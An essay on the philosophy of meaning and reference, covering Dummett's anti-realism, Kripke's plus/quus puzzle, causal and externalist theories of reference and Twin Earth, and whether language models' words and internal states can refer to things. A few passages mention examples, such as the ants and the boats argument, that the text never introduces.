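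Anti-realists accept that we understand the sentence through its words, but they deny that this gives us a truth condition that could hold without anyone being able to detect it. Realists point out that nearly everyone accepts "Socrates either sneezed in his sleep that night or he did not, whatever anyone believes." The anti-realists Crispin Wright and Neil Tennant think this shows only that people have stretched the notion of truth beyond the cases in which they learned it.

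Familiar words in a familiar arrangement do not always give a sentence a truth condition, as an example of Wittgenstein's shows. Someone who knows what "It is five o'clock here" means may feel sure that she also understands "It is five o'clock on the sun". She might explain that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock here. But the time of day at a place depends on the sun's position in the sky there, which makes no sense for a place on the sun, so her explanation does not give the sentence a truth condition.

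The example is a warning to realists, but sneezing is not much like the time of day. We can say exactly what goes wrong when we talk about the time on the sun, whereas the only unusual thing about the Socrates case is that nobody was watching, and people can sneeze unobserved. Anti-realists need an independent reason to think that this case also extends a concept too far, and the manifestation argument was supposed to provide it.

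Some realists say that our concept of truth needs very little extending to cover sentences we have no evidence for. To call "Yeti are vicious" true is just to say that yeti are vicious, and anyone can quickly learn that rule. But the rule only permits us to call a sentence true whenever we may assert it. Realists and their opponents can both accept it, because it does not settle whether we may assert that Socrates either sneezed or did not.

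Another reply targets a step in the manifestation argument. Dummett and Wright assume that if understanding is an ability that involves knowing a truth condition, then speakers must display this knowledge when they exercise the ability. The April 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Realism* suggests that Miller's *What is the Manifestation Argument?* (2002) can be read as questioning this assumption. Wright answers that attributing the knowledge to speakers is redundant, since we can describe everything they do without it. A realist may reply that the knowledge explains why their abilities belong together. A gaoler's note about a sneeze counts for the sentence about Socrates, and a report that he lay awake until dawn counts against it. Both make sense given what must have happened that night for the sentence to be true. If we only list the accepted grounds, we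 still have to explain why they count as grounds.

### Learning from "odd or even"

Dummett's acquisition argument was that nobody could teach a child the notion of an undetectable truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the word "or" could do it. We say that a coin will land heads or tails without knowing which, and that one of a million lottery tickets will win without being willing to say of any ticket that it will. We also say:

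> $D$: The number of dinosaurs on Earth was either odd or even.

Most people find $D$ trivial, because if there were dinosaurs, there was some number of them, and every whole number is odd or even. But no one will ever know the number. Someone who accepts $D$ and recognizes this can conclude that either "The number was odd" or "The number was even" is true, although we will never find out which. She has then used an everyday word to acquire the notion that Dummett said she could not learn.

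The anti-realist can accept the coin and lottery examples, which the encyclopedia presents as trouble for her account of "or". She only needs a method that is sure to settle the matter, and waiting for the toss or the draw is one. $D$ is harder for her. It is not quite an ideal example, because dinosaurs evolved gradually from other reptiles and there may be no exact number of them. A jar of coins that somebody melted down without counting avoids this problem, since the number of coins was surely odd or even.

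Dummett can say so as well, because on his late view a statement is true if someone suitably placed would have been able to establish it, and somebody could have counted the coins before they went into the furnace. On this view the melted coins are an example only of truths that *we* can no longer check. To reach truths that nobody could ever have checked, the learner has to extend her notion of truth further, perhaps to statements about infinitely many numbers, and anti-realists will again say that she has stretched it.

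Still, the acquisition argument was that a child could not form the notion at all, and there is now a plausible account of how she does. Anti-realists can object that the notion is confused, but a child can learn a confused notion, just as she could learn to talk about five o'clock on the sun.

### Whether anti-realists can recognise their own proofs

Anti-realists also have to explain how we understand new sentences, so they need compositionality as much as realists do. On their account, each word contributes to what would count as a proof of the sentences containing it. In 2009, Peter Pagin argued in the journal *Mind* that this compositional account does not fit with the rest of Dummett's theory. As *Bookclub* (2009), a blog discussion of his article, explains, Dummett's theory treats understanding a sentence as an ability to recognise proofs of it, while compositionality requires the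 meanings of the parts to determine the meaning of the whole. Pagin's companion paper, *Understanding, proofs, and compositionality*, argues that a speaker may know what the parts contribute and still not know enough to recognise a proof of the whole.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, illustrates this. For intuitionists, a proof of the conjecture is a procedure that, given any even number greater than two, produces a proof for that number. One candidate is to go through pairs of smaller primes, including pairs of the same prime, until a pair adds up to the number. Given 10, it finds 3 and 7. If the conjecture is true, this procedure works for every such number, so it is a proof by the intuitionists' definition, but we have no way to tell that it is.

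This is very close to what Dummett objected to in realism, that a condition may hold even though the speaker cannot recognise that it does. Intuitionists can reply that a proof consists of the procedure together with a proof that it always works. But then a speaker has to be able to recognise the second proof, and the definition of "every" does little to explain how she could. If Pagin is right that proof conditions have the same defect, it is hard for Dummett to reject undetectable truth conditions on the ground that speakers cannot fully manifest their grasp of them, though this does not show that anyone does grasp them.

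### The cost to mathematics and science

If the anti-realists are right, mathematicians have to give up some results that they teach to first-year students, such as the theorem that an unbroken curve that starts below zero and ends above it must equal zero somewhere. In general, intuitionists can prove only that the curve comes as close to zero as you like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that anti-realism would require extensive revision of mathematics and science, and that anti-realists must explain how a practice resting on a pervasive illusion could be as successful as modern science.

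I don't think the success of science settles much by itself, since no measurement can distinguish a value of exactly zero from one arbitrarily close to it. In 1967 the American mathematician Errett Bishop published a book that rebuilt a large part of calculus and its extensions by constructive methods, so giving up classical logic would also mean losing less mathematics than it first appears. And some philosophers doubt that classical logic needs the principle that every statement is true or false. If they are right, we might be able to give up the principle and keep the logic.

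The objection is more serious for claims about the past. Hilary Putnam held for some years that truth could not go beyond what we would be justified in asserting under ideal conditions, but he later gave this up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, he wrote in 2015 that a statement in our best theory might be false even if there is no way to verify that it is, and that his earlier essay "was wrong". Claims about the past were likely one reason he changed his mind, since he had already called it "radically misguided" to make the truth of a historical claim depend on whether anyone can decide it in the future.

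The philosopher Michael Devitt thinks it is a mistake to focus on sentences. He takes realism to be the view that things like rocks exist independently of us, and he thinks a theory of meaning cannot give us a reason to doubt that. He adds that even an idealist who believed only in sense impressions could hold that some truths about those impressions outrun our evidence. Devitt may well be right about rocks, but he leaves open how a sentence about a particular rock comes to be paired with it, which is the correlation problem.

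### Logical knowledge that answers do not show

Dummett held that understanding consists in what speakers can recognise and show. Some psychologists think that people recognise more than they show in their answers, and usually cite experiments on "conflict" syllogisms. A conflict syllogism is either a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion or an invalid one with a believable conclusion. "All birds have wings; crows have wings; so crows are birds" is of the second kind. Its conclusion is true but does not follow, because the premises would also be true if crows were bats.

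In one experiment, thirty students at the University of Leuven who had never taken a logic course judged eight syllogisms. Belief and logic conflicted in four of them and agreed in the other four. Electrodes on the palm measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal. The students got 52 per cent of the conflict problems right, compared with 89 per cent of the others, and took about 0.7 seconds longer over them. Their skin conductance was also higher on the conflict problems, and the size of the difference did not depend on how well they reasoned. When thirty other students saw the same material but were asked only whether the conclusion was believable, the difference in skin conductance disappeared. So it seems to come from trying to reason, not from the wording of the problems.

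The detailed figures complicate this, because validity made a difference only when the conclusion was believable. In that case, average skin conductance was 0.31 microsiemens for invalid arguments and 0.19 for valid ones. When the conclusion was unbelievable, it was 0.30 for both. The argument about boats is valid but has an unbelievable conclusion, and for arguments of that kind skin conductance gave no sign that people had noticed the logic. The researchers suggest that an absurd conclusion is arousing enough to mask any further effect. They may be right, but the evidence is still best for syllogisms with believable conclusions, which are not the kind philosophers tend to cite.

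Wim De Neys proposes in his 2012 review, *Bias and Conflict*, that people have intuitive logical knowledge that activates automatically when they reason. Purcell, Roberts and colleagues call this claim controversial in *Eye movements, pupil dilation, and conflict detection in reasoning*, but their results support it. Conflict between logic and belief affected people's gaze and pupil size even on trials where they answered according to belief. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011) used a simpler measure in *Biased but in Doubt*, asking people how confident they were after solving probability problems.

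The students seem to detect whether an argument is valid, which anyone with a little training can check. So the experiments provide no example of someone grasping a truth condition that nobody could detect.

Noam Chomsky's examples from grammar illustrate a similar point. In "I wonder who the men expected to see them", the word "them" can refer to the men, but in "The men expected to see them" it cannot. English speakers recognise this immediately, though almost none can say what rule they are following. Chomsky explains their judgements by unconscious knowledge of grammatical principles. The judgements are publicly observable, as Dummett wanted, but their explanation may not be. Vann McGee, an American philosopher of logic, thinks we should nevertheless keep meaning public. He asks how parents could praise a child for using a word correctly if correct use required the right mental state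 as well as the right behaviour.

### Infants and hidden objects

One way to test whether all content comes from public language is to study infants who cannot yet talk. Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, studied thirty-two infants about four months old. Half of them watched a rod slide back and forth behind a block that hid its middle, so that the two visible ends moved together. The other half saw the top end move while the bottom end stayed still. Each infant watched until her looking time had fallen by half. The experimenters then took the block away and alternately showed her an unbroken rod and two short rods with a gap where the block had been.

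Infants usually look longer at what is new to them. Those who had seen the ends move together looked much longer at the broken rod, which suggests they had perceived the rod as continuing behind the block. The other infants looked about equally at both. Movement mattered because, in further experiments, infants who saw a stationary rod showed no sign of perceiving it as one object, even though its ends lined up and had the same colour.

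For half of the infants who saw the ends move together, there was a gap behind the block. If the interpretation is right, these infants represented the hidden part of the scene wrongly. Nobody had taught them a word for it or corrected them, so this is good evidence that some content does not depend on a shared language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of chicks that also supports this conclusion. The chicks spent their first day with an object whose middle was hidden, and on the second day they approached a connected version of it rather than one with a gap.

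Anyone could look behind the block, so the content is still not about something undetectable. It is also unclear how early the ability appears, because newborns who watch a similar display seem to see two separate pieces. And the psychologists learned what the infants represented by timing how long the infants looked, which anyone in the room could have done.

### Plus and quus

Dummett and his critics both assume that use settles a good deal, and disagree about whether it settles everything. Saul Kripke, in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, gave an argument that use may settle hardly anything. Suppose that you have added many numbers in your life, but never any as large as 57. (If you have, choose a larger number. You have only ever done finitely many sums.) Now somebody asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic tells you that, if you want to use "plus" as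 you always have, you should answer 5. He says that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, which Kripke defines as follows:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

It is absurd to suppose that you meant quus, but every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as plus. Kripke asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

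If you say that you learned a general method, such as counting out one heap of marbles, then another, and then counting them all together, the sceptic will ask what you meant by "counting". Perhaps you meant "quounting", which is the same as counting unless the heap came from joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case the answer is 5. Any rule you cite to interpret your words uses more words, and he can reinterpret those too.

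A more promising reply is that you would have answered 125 if anyone had asked you. Kripke objects that some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you are not disposed to give any answer. People are also disposed to make mistakes, so your dispositions don't by themselves determine which answer you should give. Somebody who regularly forgets to carry gets many sums wrong, and we don't want to conclude that he is correctly computing some other function.

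Kripke claims that even a sceptic who knew everything about your behaviour and your inner life would find nothing to rule out quus. This is a problem for realists because the truth condition of "68 + 57 = 125" depends on which function "+" stands for. Realists said that anyone who had learned the words would know how to use them in new sentences, and Kripke asks what makes one way of using them the right one. Wright uses rule-following in his own argument against semantic realism. But anti-realists have the same problem. If counting is the canonical ground for "There are 125 coins in the jar", then past counts have to determine what a correct count would be in a new case, but they also fit quounting. Putnam's permutation argument raises a related worry about what names and predicates refer to.

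Kripke's own suggestion, which he finds in Wittgenstein, is to stop looking for a fact that makes it true that Jones means addition. We are justified in saying that he does if his answers agree with ours often enough, and no further fact is needed. This is a theory of justification conditions much like Dummett's. It describes how we treat one another, but makes it hard to explain how a whole community could get a new sum wrong.

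The American philosopher David Lewis had a different reply. He thought that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that the things that have them really are alike. Green things resemble one another, but "grue" things, which are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, do not. Lewis held that when several meanings fit our use of a word equally well, the word has the most natural one. In 1983 he applied this to Kripke's puzzle, arguing that all cases of adding are alike in a way that cases of "quadding" are not, so you mean plus unless something in your use favours quus.

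Most people who first hear the puzzle want to say that plus is a more natural meaning than quus. Lewis knew that this answer requires a strong assumption, that some things are objectively more alike than others, whatever language we use to describe them. He could not appeal instead to plus having the shorter definition, because the sceptic can describe plus as "like quus for small numbers, but different for large ones". If Lewis is right, use narrows down the candidate meanings and something outside our practice determines which one we mean. Dummett could not accept this, because he held that two speakers who agree completely about use cannot differ in meaning. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that use helps to pair our sentences with the world, but they disagree about whether anything else does.

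## The view that causal history fixes reference

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that what a word refers to depends partly on its history, especially on which person or substance people were dealing with when they began to use it. This is a form of *externalism*, the view that what a thinker's words and thoughts are about depends partly on her surroundings and on other speakers, even if she knows very little about either.

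### How a name reaches a stranger

Kripke was arguing against a theory he found in Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. It holds that speakers associate each name with a description, and that the name refers to the one thing that fits it. This works well for "Napoleon". You never met him, but you probably know that he was the French emperor who lost at Waterloo, and only one man fits that description.

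The description theory works badly for people who know little or are mistaken. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, imagines Martha, who has lived somewhere so remote that she has never heard of Barack Obama. A conspiracy theorist tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. If Martha repeats this, she says something false about Obama, although she knows no description that fits him. Luke, the logic student who texts that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, has only one belief about Peano, and it fits Gödel. If the description theory were right, his text would be a true statement about Gödel.

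In Kripke's alternative, a name's reference begins when someone gives the name to a person or thing. Parents call their baby Richard Feynman and talk about him to their friends, who mention him to others. Years later, a man in a market hears the name. He knows that Feynman is a famous physicist but can't distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann, another famous physicist. When the man uses the name, it still refers to Feynman because it reached him through a chain of speakers that goes back to the baby's naming. People can also introduce a name with a description instead of by pointing, but those who pick it up later need not know the description.

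Kripke added that, for the chain to continue, someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. If you hear "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, you lack that intention and have started a new name.

A defender of descriptions can fall back on a description that mentions the name, such as "the man my logic book calls Peano". Luke does believe something like this, but the description picks out Peano only because the book's author was already referring to him, so it relies on the chain. Luke also doesn't need true beliefs about the name's history, as Mandelkern and Linzen show by adapting a point of Kripke's. If Peano and Gödel had both gone by "Georg Kreisel" in their lifetimes and only later become known as "Peano" and "Gödel", Luke would be wrong to think that Peano's friends called him Peano, but his word would still refer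 to Peano.

Kripke offered all this as a sketch, and the British philosopher Gareth Evans found a case that the simplest version gets wrong. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland, and Europeans came to use it for the island through a misunderstanding. The reference changed even though nobody intended to change it. Evans proposed that a name refers to the main causal source of the information that speakers associate with it, and nearly everything we now associate with "Madagascar" comes from the island. This information, unlike a description that fixes a name's reference, does not have to be true of the thing named. A biography of Napoleon, for example, may be full of errors even though his life is its main causal source.

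### Twin Earth, elms and beeches

In Putnam's best-known example, from 1975, Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. A woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth believe and say the same things about what they call "water", but her word refers to H₂O and her double's refers to XYZ. If a spaceship took her to Twin Earth and she pointed to a river and said "That's water", she would be wrong. This is because people on each planet had introduced the word for the liquid around them, whatever it might turn out to be. On Putnam's view, chemists did not change the word's meaning when they later discovered what the liquid was.

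This looks like a counterexample to Dummett's view that meaning cannot differ when use is the same, because the two women would accept "There is water in this glass" on exactly the same grounds. Dummett's followers can answer that use includes more than what the women do in 1750. If chemists showed the woman from Earth that the river on Twin Earth contained a different liquid, she would withdraw her statement, and her willingness to do so is part of how she uses the word. But we would still have to mention the liquid on Earth to say when she ought to withdraw it.

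Putnam also pointed out that speakers rely on one another. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech and believe the same things about both. If one of them points to an elm and says "That's a beech", she is mistaken, so her word "beech" refers to beeches. It does because she uses it for whatever tree experts call a beech. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour.

### Brains in a vat

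In 1981 Putnam used externalism to argue against an old sceptical worry. Suppose that you have always been a brain in a vat of nutrients, and that a computer produces all your experiences. In Putnam's version, there have never been people outside the vats, only the machines that tend them. You would seem to be wrong about almost everything, with no way to find out.

Putnam relies on what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls a causal constraint on reference, which the ants in the sand do not meet. The argument runs roughly as follows:

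1. A word refers to a thing only if there is an appropriate causal connection between them.
2. The brain's word "vat" has no such connection with vats. It is connected at most with whatever in the computer produces experiences of vats.
3. So the brain's word "vat" does not refer to vats. If it refers to anything, it refers to simulated vats.
4. So when the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it thinks that it is a brain in a simulated vat. That is false, because in the simulation it has a body and walks about.
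5. If you are not a brain in a vat, then "I am a brain in a vat" is false when you think it.
6. So the sentence is false whoever thinks it.

Putnam concluded that we could not be brains in vats. He took this to refute metaphysical realism, the view that the world is the way it is regardless of what we think about it, because he thought realists must accept that we could be brains in vats.

Step 6 may not support so strong a conclusion. "I do not exist" is also false whenever anyone thinks it, but any of us might not have existed. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that you can consistently hold both that you could have been a brain in a vat and that, if you had been, you could never have thought that you were.

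The encyclopedia offers a repaired argument, adapted from the philosopher Michael McKinsey. In any situation where you have a little skill at logic, you understand that having a body rules out being a brain in a vat, so you have the concept of a brain in a vat. But if externalism is true, a brain in a vat lacks that concept. So you are not a brain in a vat in any such situation. A sceptic should question the first step, because a brain in a vat might reason as well as you do and still understand only that having a simulated body rules out being a simulated brain in a vat.

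Whether or not the brain-in-a-vat argument refutes scepticism, it shows what externalists must say about a thinker cut off from the things its words seem to name. Its words still have meaning, and most of its beliefs may even be true, but they are about something else. The length of the isolation also matters. If surgeons moved your brain into a vat tonight, you would wake up with words that had long been used for real trees and real vats, so you could still wonder whether you were in a real vat.

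### Text with a past

A text-only model seems much like a brain in a vat, in that it has never tasted an apple and cannot sort apples from oranges. But people who had eaten apples wrote the text it learns from, which makes that text different from the output of Putnam's computer.

Mandelkern and Linzen build their argument on this view. They agree with sceptics that form alone does not determine reference, but point out that the forms in a model's training text have histories. The people who wrote that text used the string "Peano" to refer to Peano, in a practice that goes back to him. If the model learns from the same sentence Luke read and then writes "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", its use of the name may refer to Peano for the same reason that Luke's does. The model need not know this history, since Luke refers to Peano even though he mistakenly thinks the name goes back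 to whoever proved incompleteness.

The argument works only if the model's use of "Peano" traces back to Peano by the *right kind* of chain, and Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive case that it does. Their positive evidence is that chatbots such as ChatGPT talk and interact in ordinary ways, which makes them look more like Luke than the ants. In an earlier version of the paper, they described the question as whether a model belongs to a linguistic community. In the published version, they discuss causal chains instead and allow that a model's words might refer even if it belongs to no such community.

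Mandelkern and Linzen also consider whether a speaker has to draw the usual inferences from a word, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". This should be easy for a language model, because it learns connections between words. Ambiguity is harder. In "Kim won't eat the kiwi", a human speaker's intention settles whether "kiwi" is the fruit or the bird. Mandelkern and Linzen think that other facts could settle it for a model. Researchers who examined BERT, a language model from 2018, found that its vectors for an ambiguous word fall into separate clusters for the different senses. The surrounding sentences would often be enough. We could plausibly use such facts to find out which sense applies, but it is less obvious that a cluster of vectors makes the word mean the bird.

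Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and lets him reply using his brainwaves. In time he writes messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would say that Izzy refers to Peano. If so, isolation from everything except text does not prevent reference, and neither does a model's lack of eyes and hands. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and this may be part of why we are confident that he refers. The example leaves open whether a system without wants or beliefs could do the same.

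### Training as a link in the chain

Koch assumes for the sake of argument that language models have no mental states, and still concludes that the names they produce refer to what our names refer to. Models cannot point at a baby and name it, but they do not need to, because the names they use already have bearers. They do need a way to join an existing causal chain.

Koch thinks the purpose of Kripke's condition about intentions is to secure continuity between earlier and later uses of a name, and to exclude new uses, such as naming an aardvark Napoleon. Human beings secure this continuity by intending to use the name as before. In a language model, pretraining secures it by adjusting the model until it uses words as the people who wrote the training text did. Koch notes that this depends on how engineers happen to build these systems, and that they could train one to depart from human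 usage. Philosophers dispute whether a speaker can borrow a name without intending to defer to earlier users.

Koch's claim that aardvark cases cannot arise is too strong. If a user writes that she has named her aardvark Napoleon and asks what to feed him, a good chatbot will use "Napoleon" for the aardvark. Koch can reply that the chatbot borrows the name from her, not from its training text, and he allows for names picked up in a chat. But then pretraining alone does not determine which chain a given use of "Napoleon" belongs to.

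Koch extends the argument from names to words for kinds. Kripke had suggested that people could introduce "gold" by pointing to samples and applying the word to whatever substance nearly all of them are made of. Speakers then pass the word on as they do names, so if a model can borrow "Feynman", it can also borrow "gold", "tiger" and "electron". Christian Nimtz and Sally Haslanger hold that many other words work this way. Speakers start from paradigm cases and apply the word to everything of the same type, provided the type is reasonably objective. Koch's examples include "money" and "point guard", a position in basketball. The argument then covers much of the vocabulary, but not "and" or "here".

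### Why water and not oxygen?

When people named water, they were also in contact with oxygen, since every sample of water contains some. Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), argues that this refutes what he calls naive externalism, the view that a word's natural history is enough by itself to give it a referent.

He relies on a theory of explanation on which asking why something happened means asking why it happened *rather than* something else, and a good answer cites a difference between the two. Paresis is a disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop, and only about one in ten of them. If John has paresis and his friends José and Maryan do not, we can explain the difference by saying he had untreated syphilis and they did not. But if José had also had untreated syphilis, John's syphilis would not explain why he has paresis and José does not.

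Naive externalism can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since H₂O figures in the history of the word and XYZ does not. But it cannot explain in the same way why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because oxygen figures in that history as well. Tracing the chain back to an original naming does not help, because oxygen was also present then.

Perhaps ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who apply "water" to pure H₂O and not to pure oxygen, but chemists' own usage varies. They also call the impure liquid they drink "water". Even in the laboratory, a chemist who wants more warm water for a bath will accept anything that is mostly H₂O with roughly the normal mix of isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of the same atoms), but one running an isotope-sensitive experiment will not. So we would have to defer to exactly the right class of chemists' uses, and it is hard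 to see how we could do that without the beliefs and discriminating abilities that naive externalists wanted to leave out.

One could object that a good answer to "Why does 'water' refer to H₂O?" need not also explain why it refers to H₂O rather than to every other candidate. Ostertag replies that "because our use traces back to H₂O" no longer explains the reference once everyone has noticed that our use also traces back to oxygen.

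Putnam can explain, as the naive externalist cannot, why "water" refers to water and not to the oxygen in a river. He held that the word applies to whatever is the same *liquid* as the samples, and the liquid in a river is water. This explanation appeals to what the people who introduced the word had in mind, so Ostertag is right that a purely causal history is not enough. But people who borrow the word later do not all have to settle the matter again. Martha refers to Obama and not to his left arm, which was also present when his parents named him, even though she has never thought about the difference, because other speakers settled it for her. A language model could presumably inherit the answer in the same way, and Mandelkern and Linzen do speak of histories of *referential use*, which involve people with thoughts.

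The objection damages a theory of how words first come to refer, but it does much less damage to the claim that a model can borrow words that already refer. Ostertag agrees that nothing in principle would stop models from referring if they could have the intentions Kripke describes, or if reference did not require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

### Do words refer, or only people?

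The linguist Giosuè Baggio and the neuroscientist Elliot Murphy raise a more basic objection in *On the referential capacity of language models*. They hold, as the philosopher P. F. Strawson did in 1950, that it is people who refer, not words. They defend *internalism*, on which a word's meaning is something like a set of instructions to other systems in the mind. They agree that Luke's text is false and that we take it to be about Peano, but they explain this by our mental models of the world and our assumption that Luke meant to tell us something. In their view, the letters on the screen do not refer to anything, any more than the ants' trail does, since a virus might have produced the message.

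The virus example shows that we cannot always tell by looking whether a message came from Luke, but it does not show that a message from Luke is no different from one sent by a virus. Mandelkern and Linzen were trying to explain that difference. Their claim is also compatible with much of what Strawson said, since they leave open whether a model refers as a speaker does.

Other objections concern the theory's scope. Causal histories suit names and words for natural kinds, but "democracy", "love" and "mathematics" do not lead back to an object that somebody once pointed at. To understand "here" and "us", we need to know where the speaker is and whom she has in mind, and it is unclear where a language model is. Koch's paradigm cases might account for "democracy", but they do not account for "here". So even if the argument works for "Peano", we cannot assume that it works for most of the words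 in a text.

Baggio and Murphy add that many of the tokens a model processes have no history of reference, such as "lessness", which OpenAI's software splits off from "motionlessness". But the individual letters in "Peano" don't refer to anything either, and the whole word still does.

A more interesting objection concerns what makes a causal theory true of somebody's words. In a community that used names as abbreviated descriptions, "Peano" might mean "whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and it would then refer to Gödel. Whether a speaker's names work this way or in Kripke's way seems to depend on how she is disposed to use them, and therefore on her mind. Baggio and Murphy conclude that even if the outside world helps to determine *what* a word refers to, facts about the mind determine *how* it refers, and they think that language models lack the mental systems needed for this.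 Externalists can accept that the mind determines how a word refers, but reply that the minds of the people who wrote the training text made "Peano" a name of Kripke's kind, and that the model received it as one.

They also ask us to imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. It might be as fluent and accurate as a model trained on Wikipedia. They think it obvious that this would tell us nothing about reference. But an externalist would say, strange as it sounds, that none of the ant model's words refer to anything, because no one ever used those strings to refer.

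Baggio and Murphy still want to judge whether what models write is true. If a chatbot states that Peano taught in Bologna, we want to call that false, and not merely false on some reader's interpretation. They therefore suggest that although a model cannot refer to Peano or electrons, its text can be *about* them, in the sense that it has the same subject matter as it would if a person had written it. This concedes a good deal, since a sentence that is about Peano, and false because of what Peano did, has most of what Mandelkern and Linzen wanted for it.

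### Joining a community

Everyone in this debate except the internalists allows that a model's words would refer if it took part in our practice of using them. Millière and Buckner warn against making the conditions for taking part trivial. Putnam required speakers to be able to intend certain things, such as to use "water" for the same stuff as other people do. It is controversial whether a language model can intend such things, and Millière and Buckner would like to see experiments on whether models can defer to people as Putnam and Kripke describe.

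One answer, attributed to the philosopher Patrick Butlin, is that training is already a form of deference, because it makes a model use words the way people do. This has some merit, but matching people's usage is not quite deference in Putnam's sense. Someone who defers about beeches will accept correction from a botanist even if all her friends make the same mistake. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting its training text, so if most of the writers confuse beeches with elms, it rewards the model for confusing them too. A model might still learn to give more weight to botanists, but that wouldn't follow from pretraining alone, and someone would have to test for it.

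### From output words to internal states

If all these objections fail and "Peano" in a chatbot's reply refers to Peano, the reply can be true or false, which matters to anyone who uses it. But the same is true of "Peano" in a printed encyclopedia, and we can't infer from the word's reference whether the vectors the model computed while producing the reply refer to anything.

Kripke's chain does not obviously extend to those vectors. Speakers pass the same word on to one another, but nobody ever named Peano with a vector or passed one on, and two models trained on the same text will usually compute different vectors. A vector might inherit its reference from the word "Peano", since it is the model's stand-in for that word, but it could equally well be about the word itself. Its causes include the letters in the prompt, the training sentences, the people who wrote them and, furthest back,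 Peano. If it is about Peano, something must make it about him rather than about one of the nearer causes. This is like the question about water and oxygen, except that the model cannot inherit the answer from earlier speakers, because they never used the vector.

Evans's theory comes closer, because it concerns the information that a speaker has. Koch suggests that the counterpart in a model is statistical data about the words that occur around a name. Most of the data for "Peano" probably came from Peano. But Koch uses this to say what the model's *word* refers to, and in his sense of "information", even a notebook can contain information about Obama. The notebook's contents are about Obama because of the person who wrote them down. To be about Peano without such help, a vector would need two things that a causal history alone doesn't provide: a role in the model, such as guiding what the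 model goes on to write about him, and a standard by which the vector could get him wrong.

If history is nevertheless part of what gives internal states their content, examining a model may not be enough to determine what its states are about. Suppose engineers on Earth and Twin Earth each train a model on everything written on their planet before 1750, and the two bodies of text are the same letter for letter. If the models start with the same weights and are trained on the text in the same order, they will end up identical. In the output of one, "water" refers to H₂O, and in the output of the other it refers to XYZ. If the internal states inherit these referents, then identical activations are about different liquids, and no measurement of either model could reveal which. A researcher would have to learn which planet the training text came from.

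## The view that internal role and structure fix content

According to *conceptual-role semantics*, a concept gets its content from its role in a person's thinking, which includes what leads her to apply it and what she infers when she does. For example, someone asked what a postage stamp is will probably say that you buy one and stick it on a letter so that the post office will deliver it. On this view, the concept of a stamp gets its content from its connections to concepts such as buying, letters and delivery. Dummett also explained meaning by use, but he meant the public use of sentences, whereas a conceptual role can include inferences that a person never mentions to anyone.

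A language model has never posted a letter, but its internal states are related to one another in many ways. If such relations fix content, the model is more likely to have contents of its own than if content requires interaction with the things represented, such as stamps.

### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use conceptual roles to answer Bender and Koller's octopus argument. They think Bender and Koller assumed, without showing it, that reference is the key to meaning.

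Their example is the postage stamp. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see, or stamps bigger than a house for very large parcels. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. You have never considered most of these, but you would recognise them as stamps if people paid for them and attached them to letters to get the letters delivered. When credit cards were introduced, people understood without being taught separately that they could buy stamps with them. We also understand phrases that refer to nothing, such as "aphid-sized accordion".

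These examples show that there is more to meaning than reference, but they are less convincing as evidence that there can be meaning without reference. You understand "aphid-sized accordion" because you know what aphids and accordions are, and both words refer. The word "stamp" can apply to every possible stamp without anyone having thought of them all in advance. People in 1750 referred to water although they had seen very little of it. Abstract words such as "justice" are a better case for Piantadosi and Hill, because it is hard to say what "justice" would refer to.

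Another example, from the philosopher Ned Block, is Newton's second law, $f = m \cdot a$, which relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most people who learned it at school cannot say what force or mass ultimately is, yet their thoughts about the law still have meaning.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role. Like colour, it matters for some concepts and not for others. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts look like, so it lacks part of the role of "coconut". But people who don't know that water is H₂O also lack part of the role of "water", and there was never a moment when that word went from meaningless to meaningful.

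On this account, working out what a model means requires examining how its internal states relate to one another. Its architecture, its training data and the fact that it learned by predicting tokens are not enough. If a model assigns a high probability to the claim that people put stamps on letters to have them delivered, it already has part of the role of "stamp". Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn such roles from text because people's concepts produced the text, much as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements. They also cite a result showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with several changing quantities from a record of just one of them.

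### Whether the role also picks out the thing

Piantadosi and Hill claim in passing that anyone who has the right relationships among her concepts can determine what those concepts refer to. This is much stronger than saying that a model's states have some meaning. A model's concept of a stamp could have much the same role as yours and still not be about stamps.

Twin Earth counts against the stronger claim, since "water" has the same role for the woman and her double but refers to different liquids. Some philosophers, including Block, therefore treat role and reference as separate factors in meaning.

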